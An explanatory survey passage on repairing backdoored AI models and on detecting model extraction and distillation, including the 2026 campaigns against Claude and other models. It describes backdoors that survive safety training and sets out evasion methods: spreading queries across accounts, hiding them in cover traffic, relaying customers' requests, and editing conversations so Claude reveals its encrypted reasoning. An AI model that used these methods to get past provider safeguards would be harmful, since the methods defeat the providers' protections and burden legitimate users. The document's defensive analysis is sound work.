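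A recent attempt to switch backdoors off had the same problem. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tried to push the activations of 16 backdoored models away from the bad behaviour. A direction built from Anthropic's generic questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. An alert from a probe is therefore a reason to withhold the answer, but withholding it leaves the backdoor in the model.

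### Repairing or replacing the model

The simplest response to a backdoored download is to stop using it. This is especially easy with an adapter, because the original model is unchanged. A company that has merged the adapter into the model can reload the original if it kept a copy.

A company that trained the model itself can delete the poisoned examples and train again. Retraining might take an afternoon for a small fraud model, but it could cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Reverting to an earlier version is faster if the company knows when the poison arrived. A spam filter that learns from new mail every day could return to last month's version and relearn from checked messages. The filter would miss recent kinds of spam until then, and reverting wouldn't help if the poison had been there from the start.

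Deleting most of a large batch of poisoned documents may still leave a working backdoor, since about 250 can be enough to create one. The results of *Homeopathic Learning* suggest that partial cleaning could even strengthen a backdoor if it turns a dataset that was nearly all poison into a mix of poisoned and similar clean examples. Discarding everything from the source of the poison, including examples that look clean, would be safer.

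Repair without full retraining is cheaper but less certain. TrojAI measured it with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy on normal inputs from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

On image classifiers, removing selected weights scored only 0.52. A method that corrects the model's activations as it runs, from the research institute SRI, scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). But SRI first trained its method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few companies would have such a collection. Another method, SEAM, trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of clean examples.

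Language models are harder to repair. Anthropic showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive several kinds of safety training, and that training on adversarial examples sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a more specialised form of adversarial training that, without knowledge of the trigger, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested. Reese and colleagues still conclude that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

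If a scanner has recovered the trigger, a company can block prompts containing it while preparing a replacement model. The block should also cover partial versions of the trigger, since these often activate the backdoor too.

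## Detecting model extraction from queries alone

Model extraction leaves the original model unchanged, so testing its weights cannot detect it. The provider has the queries and usually some information about accounts, payments and networks. An attacker can disguise the account information, so researchers have studied how well extraction can be detected from the queries alone.

Stateful detectors catch evasion by looking for near-copies of one input. They are of little use against extraction, because someone who wants to copy a language model's skill at maths can send thousands of different problems, any one of which an honest student might ask. A detector for extraction has to find something odd about the whole collection of queries.

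The provider could also alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe a difficult trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful. Monitoring avoids that trade-off because it leaves the answers unchanged, unless somebody acts on a false alarm.

### Distances between one client's queries

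*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early detector for extraction, when the usual targets were image classifiers. Most of the attacks it covers start with a few real images. The attacker gets the model's labels for them, trains a copy, uses the copy to make altered versions of the images, and sends those to the model too.

PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier image that the same client sent and the model put in the same class. For an honest client, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes new images from old ones tends to produce the same distance repeatedly. For example, if the attacker changes every pixel of a 784-pixel image by a tenth of the brightness range, the new image is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from the old one. Many such images would put a tall spike in the curve at 2.8.

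Once PRADA has more than 100 distances for a client, it discards the extreme ones and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test. The test score is close to 1 if the distances fit a bell curve and lower if they don't. PRADA raises an alert when the score falls below a threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a third after 5,560. Simulated harmless clients set off no false alarms. On a model that recognises traffic signs, PRADA missed one of four attacks at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms when a simulated car repeatedly photographed the same sign while driving towards it.

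An attacker can hide the spike by adding useless queries that fill out the curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least 3 to 10 extra queries for each original one. Spreading the original queries across many accounts avoids those extra queries. PRADA keeps a separate record for each client, so if 200 accounts send 50 queries each, the attacker collects 10,000 answers without any account reaching the 100 distances that the test needs. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts would defeat PRADA. Merging all the records wouldn't be an easy fix, because most of the distances would then be between unrelated customers' images.

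PRADA also depends on the attacker making artificial images. *D-ADD* (2025) describes PRADA as unsuitable against attacks such as KnockoffNets, which can use ordinary photos.

### Comparing a window of traffic with past traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that tests many users' queries together. It compares a window of traffic, normally 1,500 queries, with past traffic that the provider believes to be harmless. Splitting a campaign among accounts doesn't help the attacker if all the accounts' queries are in the same window.

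The detector first turns each query into an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how much two collections differ. In words, the squared MMD is

average similarity within the harmless batch + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the two

In symbols, if the harmless batch has m embeddings x and the new window has n embeddings y,

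MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m − 1) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n − 1) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a query with itself. The function k measures the similarity between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Suppose the average similarity within the harmless batch is 0.40. If the new window contains more of the same traffic, all three averages are about 0.40, and the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. If the window contains only an attacker's medical questions, their average similarity might be 0.60 to one another and 0.35 to the harmless queries. The result is then 0.40 + 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.30.

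Harmless queries in the window weaken this signal quickly. If the attacker supplies a share ρ of the queries, the expected result is ρ² times the result for a window of only attack queries. A 10% share would reduce a result of 0.30 to 0.003, and a 5% share would reduce it to 0.00075.

The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. The detector compares each new window with 20 harmless batches and raises an alert if the average MMD² is above the threshold.

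A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally give about 5% false alarms, but Liu and colleagues measured only 0.3%. The averaging probably explains the difference, since it evens out chance variation that remains in the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When they used one harmless batch instead of 20, the false alarm rate was 5.3%.

They tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and harmless queries, alongside a version of PRADA adapted to work on the same windows:

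| Attacker's share of the window | MMD: windows flagged | Adapted PRADA: windows flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

PRADA did even worse in its original form. It raised alarms on 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, so it was about as accurate as random guessing.

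The 14 pairs behind the MMD averages differ greatly. In 12 of them, the attack queries came from Wikipedia text or random words, and the harmless ones came from standard datasets such as film reviews and news articles. Another pair used reading-comprehension questions with and without an attacker's template. Only one pair used real chatbot messages (questions about medicine) as the harmless traffic.

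With a 5% share, the detector caught every attack on the film-review model IMDB, where it only had to distinguish Wikipedia text from film reviews. It caught 4% in two pairs where the harmless queries were also based on Wikipedia, and 47% in the pair with real medical messages. The 47% figure is the most relevant to a chatbot company, though it varied a lot between runs.

Larger windows also improved detection on five of the pairs. When the attacker sent 5% of the queries, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. But 5% is a very large campaign for a busy service, amounting to 50,000 queries a day if the service receives a million. A campaign making up 0.1% of the traffic would produce only a millionth of the full signal.

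Liu and colleagues also tried attacks that chose queries to resemble harmless traffic. In the one setting they tested, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to as low as 70%, and the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Both kinds of attack were still detected every time at shares of 10% or more. An attacker with a larger supply of queries might do better.

Detection also suffers if the supposedly harmless records contain attack queries. When 1% of the records were attack queries, detection fell from 59.7% to 31.0% for traffic with a 5% share of attack queries. When 5% of the records were attack queries, detection fell to 0.3% and false alarms rose to 62.7%. A provider that had unknowingly been under attack for months could end up with a detector that treats the attack as normal.

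### A trial on real chat logs

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested several detectors on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat has no account names, so Khilar treated each scrambled internet address as an account. Khilar designed the detectors using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then ran them once, without further changes, on data from 17 later weeks.

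For each test, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 from a simulated campaign. The campaign accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, or 33 each, which is typical for an ordinary user in the data. A detection counted only if the detector raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised none on the same week's traffic without it.

The detectors look for groups of accounts whose interests differ from normal in the same way. They turn each account's queries into a vector that shows how its topics differ from those of the previous four weeks. The most reliable detector, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, subtracts the average vector and compares every pair of accounts a and b by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

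similarity = (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|)

Suppose a campaign's maths questions give one of its accounts the vector (6, 8). If half of the account's queries were ordinary messages, the vector would shrink to about (3, 4), but it would still point the same way. The cosine depends only on direction, so the account would look just as similar to the rest of the campaign. With real data the match is less exact, because ordinary messages add noise.

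Hollowed selection then picks the group of accounts with the strongest common direction. It scores the group by how tightly the queries cluster around a broad topic, compared with how many are near-copies of one another. An alarm goes off if the score is above the 99th percentile of scores from earlier weeks.

Khilar's original detector, the two-scale test, uses the same score but also counts how long the vectors are when it chooses a group. One person who only asks about chemistry can therefore distract it. A third detector, multi-outlier selection, tries up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. On the 17 later weeks, the results were:

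| Traffic added to the week | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of generated maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, half ordinary messages | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Hardest campaign to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless benchmark from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

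So the simplest distributed campaign was easy to catch, even though each account looked ordinary. In the earlier weeks, detectors that judged one account at a time had caught at most 1% of such campaigns. A campaign that used ordinary messages as cover evaded two of the three detectors, but hollowed selection still caught it about half the time. That rose to 96% when Khilar included less active accounts.

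An alarm from the two-scale test provides a useful but incomplete list of suspect accounts. In the earlier weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so banning them would leave most of the campaign running.

The results have limits. People chatting on a website may behave differently from companies that send queries by software, and the internet addresses only roughly correspond to accounts. The main tests also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, which a patient attacker might use. The false alarm rates are based on 17 weeks, only two or three of which had any false alarm. Khilar is reassuringly open about failure, though, and reports that 74 of the 184 predictions written down before the experiments were wrong.

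### Harmless users who act alike

Harmless queries can look coordinated. For example, hundreds of students may ask about the same problems just before a homework deadline, or a company may send similar prompts from several accounts. A detector that searches for unusual groups will always find some, so its alarm threshold has to be higher than the scores that harmless groups normally reach. It therefore catches a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most unusual harmless groups. Khilar calls this the "benign-coordination barrier".

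Some campaigns may therefore be impossible to detect reliably from queries. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in 10 weeks out of 100. A detector that caught the campaign half the time would also raise an alarm in about 5 of those 10 weeks, for a false alarm rate of at least 5%. If the provider accepts only 1%, the detector can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. In general,

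highest possible detection rate = accepted false alarm rate / share of weeks with a matching harmless group

A better algorithm can't overcome this limit, because the queries contain no difference to detect. An attacker who resells access to the model and forwards real customers' questions might come close to such a perfect match. Khilar didn't simulate this case.

Benchmarking is a more everyday problem. Companies often test a model by sending it a standard set of questions, which Khilar simulated with school maths problems. The two-scale test flagged these harmless runs about as often as it flagged extraction (see table). In the earlier weeks, it had also caught campaigns of human-written maths questions more often than campaigns of generated ones (94% against 79%). Khilar concludes that the test detects groups whose topics are rare in ordinary traffic, whatever their reason for asking.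 A provider would need to talk to the customer, or at least look at the account, before acting.

The similarity among harmless accounts also changes over time. Khilar compared it with the similarity after shuffling the same queries randomly among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the earlier weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, so a provider can't assume that a detection threshold that worked in the past still works.

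### Why false alarms rose to 11.6%

Khilar also ran Liu and colleagues' MMD test on the earlier weeks. The threshold was set to give 1% false alarms, but the actual rate was 11.6%.

Liu and colleagues drew their harmless test windows from the same fixed collection as the windows that set the threshold, so the two sets differed only by chance. Real traffic changes from week to week. If a new programming tool becomes popular, many people ask about it at once, and that week's queries differ from past ones even without an attack. The number of active users also varies, which shifts most detectors' scores. The two-scale test is less affected because it compares two measurements of the same group, so changes that affect both mostly cancel out. Its false alarm rate in the same trial was 0.7%.

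A weekly test with an 11.6% false alarm rate would raise about six false alarms a year. Staff would have to search a whole week's traffic each time, because MMD doesn't flag individual accounts. The 11.6% estimate comes from only 24 weeks, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

MMD still distinguished attacked weeks from ordinary ones fairly well. With a threshold chosen in hindsight to give 1% false alarms, it caught 58% of the maths campaigns, compared with 80% for the two-scale test. Its main problem was that a threshold based on past weeks didn't suit the following week.

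Updating the threshold regularly helps with drift but can make a slowly growing attack harder to detect. When Khilar's simulated campaign grew slowly during the weeks that set the threshold, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and multi-outlier selection's fell from 89% to zero. Khilar recommends keeping an older, fixed set of records for comparison. In the earlier weeks, this restored only part of the lost detection and raised the false alarm rate to 5.2%.

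### When few of the accounts are hostile

The campaigns in the main trial made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. A real provider might have 50 hostile accounts among 100,000 active ones, or 0.05%. Khilar also tried lower shares, between 0.4% and 2.5%, and found no detector that caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms low.

When Khilar gave the two-scale score the correct list of 50 campaign accounts, they still scored above the threshold, even in a group of 10,000. The detector failed because it picked other accounts first, including harmless groups with a stronger common interest.

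Multi-outlier selection can detect campaigns despite those groups. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, it found at least 93% of the simple maths campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts. But with a threshold that a provider could have set in advance, the best version had a 5% false alarm rate instead of 1%. Khilar created these larger sets of accounts by combining users from different weeks, which breaks up many of the harmless groups, so detection would probably be harder in real traffic.

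This is the most serious problem with using such a detector on its own. A large provider could divide its customers into smaller groups, but that would also spread the campaign's accounts across those groups. When Khilar put one hostile account into each small group, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

### What undetected campaigns learned

To avoid detection, an attacker may have to give up many of a campaign's most useful questions. To measure the effect, Khilar trained a small language model with 360 million parameters on the questions and answers from each campaign, then tested it on 400 school maths problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training.

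| Campaign of 3,000 queries | Gain in percentage points | Share of the full gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated maths problems | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary messages | 7.6 | 73% |
| Maths problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% |
| Real users' messages, with extra maths | 2.2 | 21% |

No detector reliably caught the last two campaigns, which kept at most 42% of the gain. The attacker ran short of questions that were both useful and convincing. Khilar used a small language model to rewrite the maths problems, and only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as real users' messages.

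The 42% figure could easily be higher for a capable attacker, because a current frontier model would probably imitate users much better than the small one did. The evidence is thin, since a gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 extra problems out of 400, and Khilar trained each model twice. The answers came from existing datasets and logs instead of a live model under attack.

Attackers can also hide their queries without reducing what their model gains if it already has most of the skill. Another small model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and no more from 900, apparently because it only needed to learn the expected form of the answers. Mixing in ordinary messages didn't reduce its gain.

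Even quick detection may come after an attacker has made much of the possible gain. A typical maths campaign set off its first alarm at the end of the first week, after about 1,640 queries. By then, the 360-million-parameter model would have gained about 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000 queries.

### How much an ideal monitor would miss

Khilar also worked out how much an attacker could do without the best possible query monitor detecting it. This monitor is given the accounts to watch and the exact rate at which ordinary users ask useful questions. It still has to allow for ordinary users sometimes asking more of these questions than usual by chance.

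If ordinary users' queries are useful with probability p, the number of extra useful queries that an attacker can hide among n queries is about

extra = √(2 × p × (1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

where α is the accepted false alarm rate. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary queries were useful for learning maths. Over twelve weeks, 1,640 queries a week add up to 19,680. With α = 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.61, so

extra = √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.61) ≈ 51

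Ordinary users would send about 291 useful queries in the same number of messages. That count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17, so the attacker could send about 342, which is three standard deviations more.

Slow copying is very inefficient because the number of extra useful queries an attacker can hide grows only with the square root of the total sent. An attacker who sends four times as many queries can hide only twice as many useful ones. Hiding 5,100 instead of 51 would take 10,000 times as many queries, or about 2,300 years at the same weekly rate.

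Real detectors perform far worse than this bound. In the hardest campaign to detect, half of the queries were useful, or about 820 a week. That is roughly 800 more than ordinary users would send, yet hollowed selection caught the campaign only 4% of the time. The bound describes what a monitor might achieve if it already knew which accounts to suspect, but in large populations the detectors failed to find those accounts.

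### Starting from a few known accounts

Evidence other than queries, such as payment or network records, can identify the first suspects. Khilar assumed that these records had already exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts. Comparing queries then found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts in populations of up to 10,000. The test also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, which would rarely be true. Providers do have payment and network records, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company traced one campaign through request metadata and signs in its infrastructure.

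The timing of queries can also help. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for signs of a program sharing work among many accounts. If eight copies of a program take turns using 40 accounts, no more than eight accounts are busy at once, and the number stays unusually steady. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the others with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several kinds of program. An attacker can avoid leaving this pattern, with a loss of speed that ranges from none to almost half.

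A provider can also slow down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and check whether other accounts become busier, which would suggest that the same operator is moving work to them. In Khilar's simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to unflagged accounts, but it also flagged a harmless team with a shared work queue 82% to 98% of the time. Both methods can show that accounts work together, but a company that spreads its own jobs over ten accounts produces the same evidence as someone extracting the model.

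## How AI companies detected large-scale copying of their models

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that outsiders had tried to copy their models. Anthropic explained how it used payment, network and other account records to trace several campaigns to particular companies. Google and Anthropic used their own detection systems, not purchased MLDR or AIDR products. Nearly all the published figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check them against the logs.

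### The first reports, in February 2026

On 12 February, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, so a detector that looks for unusual topics might have missed them. But they shared an instruction to write the reasoning in the same language as the question, which probably helped Google link them. Google concluded that the senders wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

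Google says its systems detected the attack as it happened and protected the model's internal reasoning. It also blocked the accounts, according to Android Authority. Google did not name any suspects. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the company attributed most such attempts to private firms or researchers and said they came from around the world.

The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, a law and policy website.

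Anthropic published a more detailed account on 23 February. It reported over 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It blamed three Chinese companies, attributing over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

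The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which an honest business could easily reach. The prompts were clearer evidence of copying. In one example from Anthropic, the prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A single request like this looks harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic used other records to find out who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in sync, as if a program were dividing the work among them. Anthropic then used request metadata, the technical details that accompany a query, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the links harder to see, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

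With MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and network infrastructure, and compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That alone would be weak evidence, because any keen customer might switch just as fast. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same actors on their platforms.

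A monitor that receives only queries and answers would have lacked most of this evidence, so a company that buys a monitoring product would still need to connect it to payment and network records. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, expects smaller companies to face similar attacks on their own AI tools.

### Larger campaigns and relayed customers

In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest known campaign against its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers, which reported 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, the count had grown to over 151 million exchanges for May to July, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

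The two counts overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but to reach 151 million by the end of July, the campaign would have needed at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June. The published figures don't show whether the daily rate of copying more than tripled after the letter or Anthropic later recognised earlier traffic that it had missed.

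Alibaba's requests all contained the same fixed text, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. The accounts were better disguised, with throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet lines. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, so a shared proxy isn't enough to show that the same company is behind two accounts.

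The September report gives these figures for five companies. The daily averages are each total divided by the number of days, so they do not show large peaks, such as Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
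| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of these exchanges didn't produce reasoning to copy. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected, grade answers and filter training data.

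Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, which makes the copying much harder to recognise. Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek looked for customers who used outside coding tools and relayed some of their requests to Claude.

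In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The questions also came from real people, so relayed traffic is close to a perfect match with harmless traffic. Khilar showed that no query monitor can reliably detect copying when the match is perfect.

Anthropic doesn't say which signal led it to the relays, but one of the copying methods might have left unusually clear evidence. Claude returned a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text, and customers sent the reference back when they continued a conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Anthropic issues every reference, so it could in principle notice one used in the wrong session. An honest customer would have much less reason to move a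 reference between sessions than to ask many maths questions.

Some copying involves no suspicious queries. The Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The people in those conversations were using Claude for their own purposes, and SenseTime didn't need an account to get the records. Anthropic probably learned of the purchases because SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software.

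Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect conversations. Part of its evidence is that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This is suggestive, but a reseller might choose the same models because its customers can't easily buy them elsewhere.

### The US government's advisory

In September, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made similar accusations in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. The targets included Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok.

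The agencies recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription. Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. An account shared by ten people may run close to its limit day and night, which one person typing questions could not do. The agencies also suggest looking for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and for accounts that send requests at the rate of a large business.

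A provider can check these signals without reading any prompts. But one programmer who leaves several agents running overnight could produce the same pattern, so heavy usage is a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it.

The advisory partly supports the companies' claims, though it has problems of its own. Its section on DeepSeek says the company copied 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" but doesn't explain how the agencies know. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025.

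The agencies also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, in which Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up. Either the agencies have evidence that Anthropic lacked, perhaps from another platform that sells access to Claude, or one of the two accounts is incomplete or wrong.

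### Disputes over the accusations

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Its silence doesn't confirm the accusations, and without a detailed reply or access to the logs, outsiders mostly have to decide how much to trust Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

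Anthropic also has a political interest. In its February statement, it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for US controls on exports of advanced chips. According to TechInformed, Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, suggested that this might explain the timing. Anthropic's motive to publish is a good reason to want someone else to examine the evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence false.

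Other doubts concern how much the copying matters. Fortune (2026) asked where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins, since AI companies routinely distil their own models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models further. The number of exchanges doesn't measure that contribution, because a million easy questions might teach a model less than a thousand hard ones, and a company may collect far more data than it uses.

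Uren accepts that the copying is real but doubts that the US government can stop it. Proxy services also sell to students, researchers and programmers in China, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The services can afford these discounts partly because they collect free credits for new accounts, split one subscription among several people and sell the conversation logs to AI developers. As long as ordinary customers want access, the services will keep generating logs as a by-product.

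### What the responses cost legitimate users

A proxy service can quickly replace a banned account, so Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network before acting, then ban many accounts together. Proxy services often use API keys (passwords for programs) stolen from legitimate businesses, and closing the account a stolen key belongs to could cut off the victim as well. Bans also cut off the proxy's ordinary customers, although they are using Claude in a way that Anthropic forbids.

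Identity checks make new accounts more expensive to open. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The tighter checks also create extra work for the students, researchers and small firms that these schemes are meant to help. Determined resellers can still get through. Uren describes suppliers who forge identity documents and, if that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit people for in-person checks.

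Another response is to withhold the model's reasoning. If a copier asks a hard maths question and gets only the final number, a model trained on that answer learns little about how to solve the next one. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, along with the full version in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software sends this block back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

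Copiers found that they could edit the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would decrypt the thinking block and print its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that everything before the block is unchanged and returns an error if it isn't. The check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the API, the interface for programs. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On some models, only the account that produced a thinking block, or a linked account, can use the block.

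Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long one, insert a reminder or change the tools available to the model. They have to update their software or let the service drop the blocks, and dropping them can make answers considerably longer and so more expensive. Summaries also make it harder for users to work out why an answer is wrong.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a classifier that blocks requests designed to extract Claude's reasoning. For example, it caught attempts to have Claude translate earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic says the classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

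Copying makes up a much larger share of traffic than most attacks do, so this classifier could be fairly precise. Suppose Claude received a billion harmless requests a day, and the classifier caught all 3 million of Alibaba's requests on its busiest day. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also block a million harmless requests, so its precision would be 75%. But the customers who sent those harmless requests would pay for answers they didn't get.

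The three agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. As with the false decisions that HiddenLayer's product could return, honest customers flagged by mistake wouldn't know their answers had been altered, whereas blocked customers could complain. The agencies also report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so honest customers may be the most likely to be fooled.

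Anthropic's document for Fable 5, quoted in a June post by Willison (2026), says that users can see interventions against distillation. It also describes hidden limits on requests for help with developing frontier language models, so a customer doing legitimate research of that kind could have got weaker help without an explanation.

Anthropic says it also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and the agencies recommend comparing activity across all of them. This could reveal a campaign that sends a small share of its traffic to each provider. With sharing, though, a business wrongly flagged by one company might lose access to several.

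Investigating a relay also intrudes on the privacy of the people whose requests pass through it. Anthropic's September report describes what some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers were working on, including internal company documents and police software. Those customers had no reason to think that Anthropic would receive their requests or that its investigators would see them.

### The claim of a 90 to 99% reduction

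On 12 October, Anthropic announced that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls this "early evidence". The figure covers only "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A distiller who collected only summaries and final answers would therefore reduce the count to almost nothing while still copying the model. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this would still be worthwhile. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries.

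How much protection the summaries gave depends on the model's score before training, which wasn't reported. The summaries provided 58% of the full gain if the model started at 60%, but only 17% if it started at 70%.

The announcement also included evidence of better detection. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began, and says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. But 许 doesn't say how much the bans, the classifier and the restrictions on reasoning each contributed to the reduction. Reuters mainly credits the restrictions, which is plausible because withholding reasoning lowers a count of extracted reasoning even if detection doesn't improve.

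Anthropic may have the data to separate the effects. On several models, the new check on edited conversations applies only to accounts created since 31 August, and older accounts can still edit theirs. Comparing how much suspected copiers extract through the two groups of accounts would give only a rough estimate of the check's effect, because copiers who know about the exemption will prefer older accounts, including ones they access with stolen keys.

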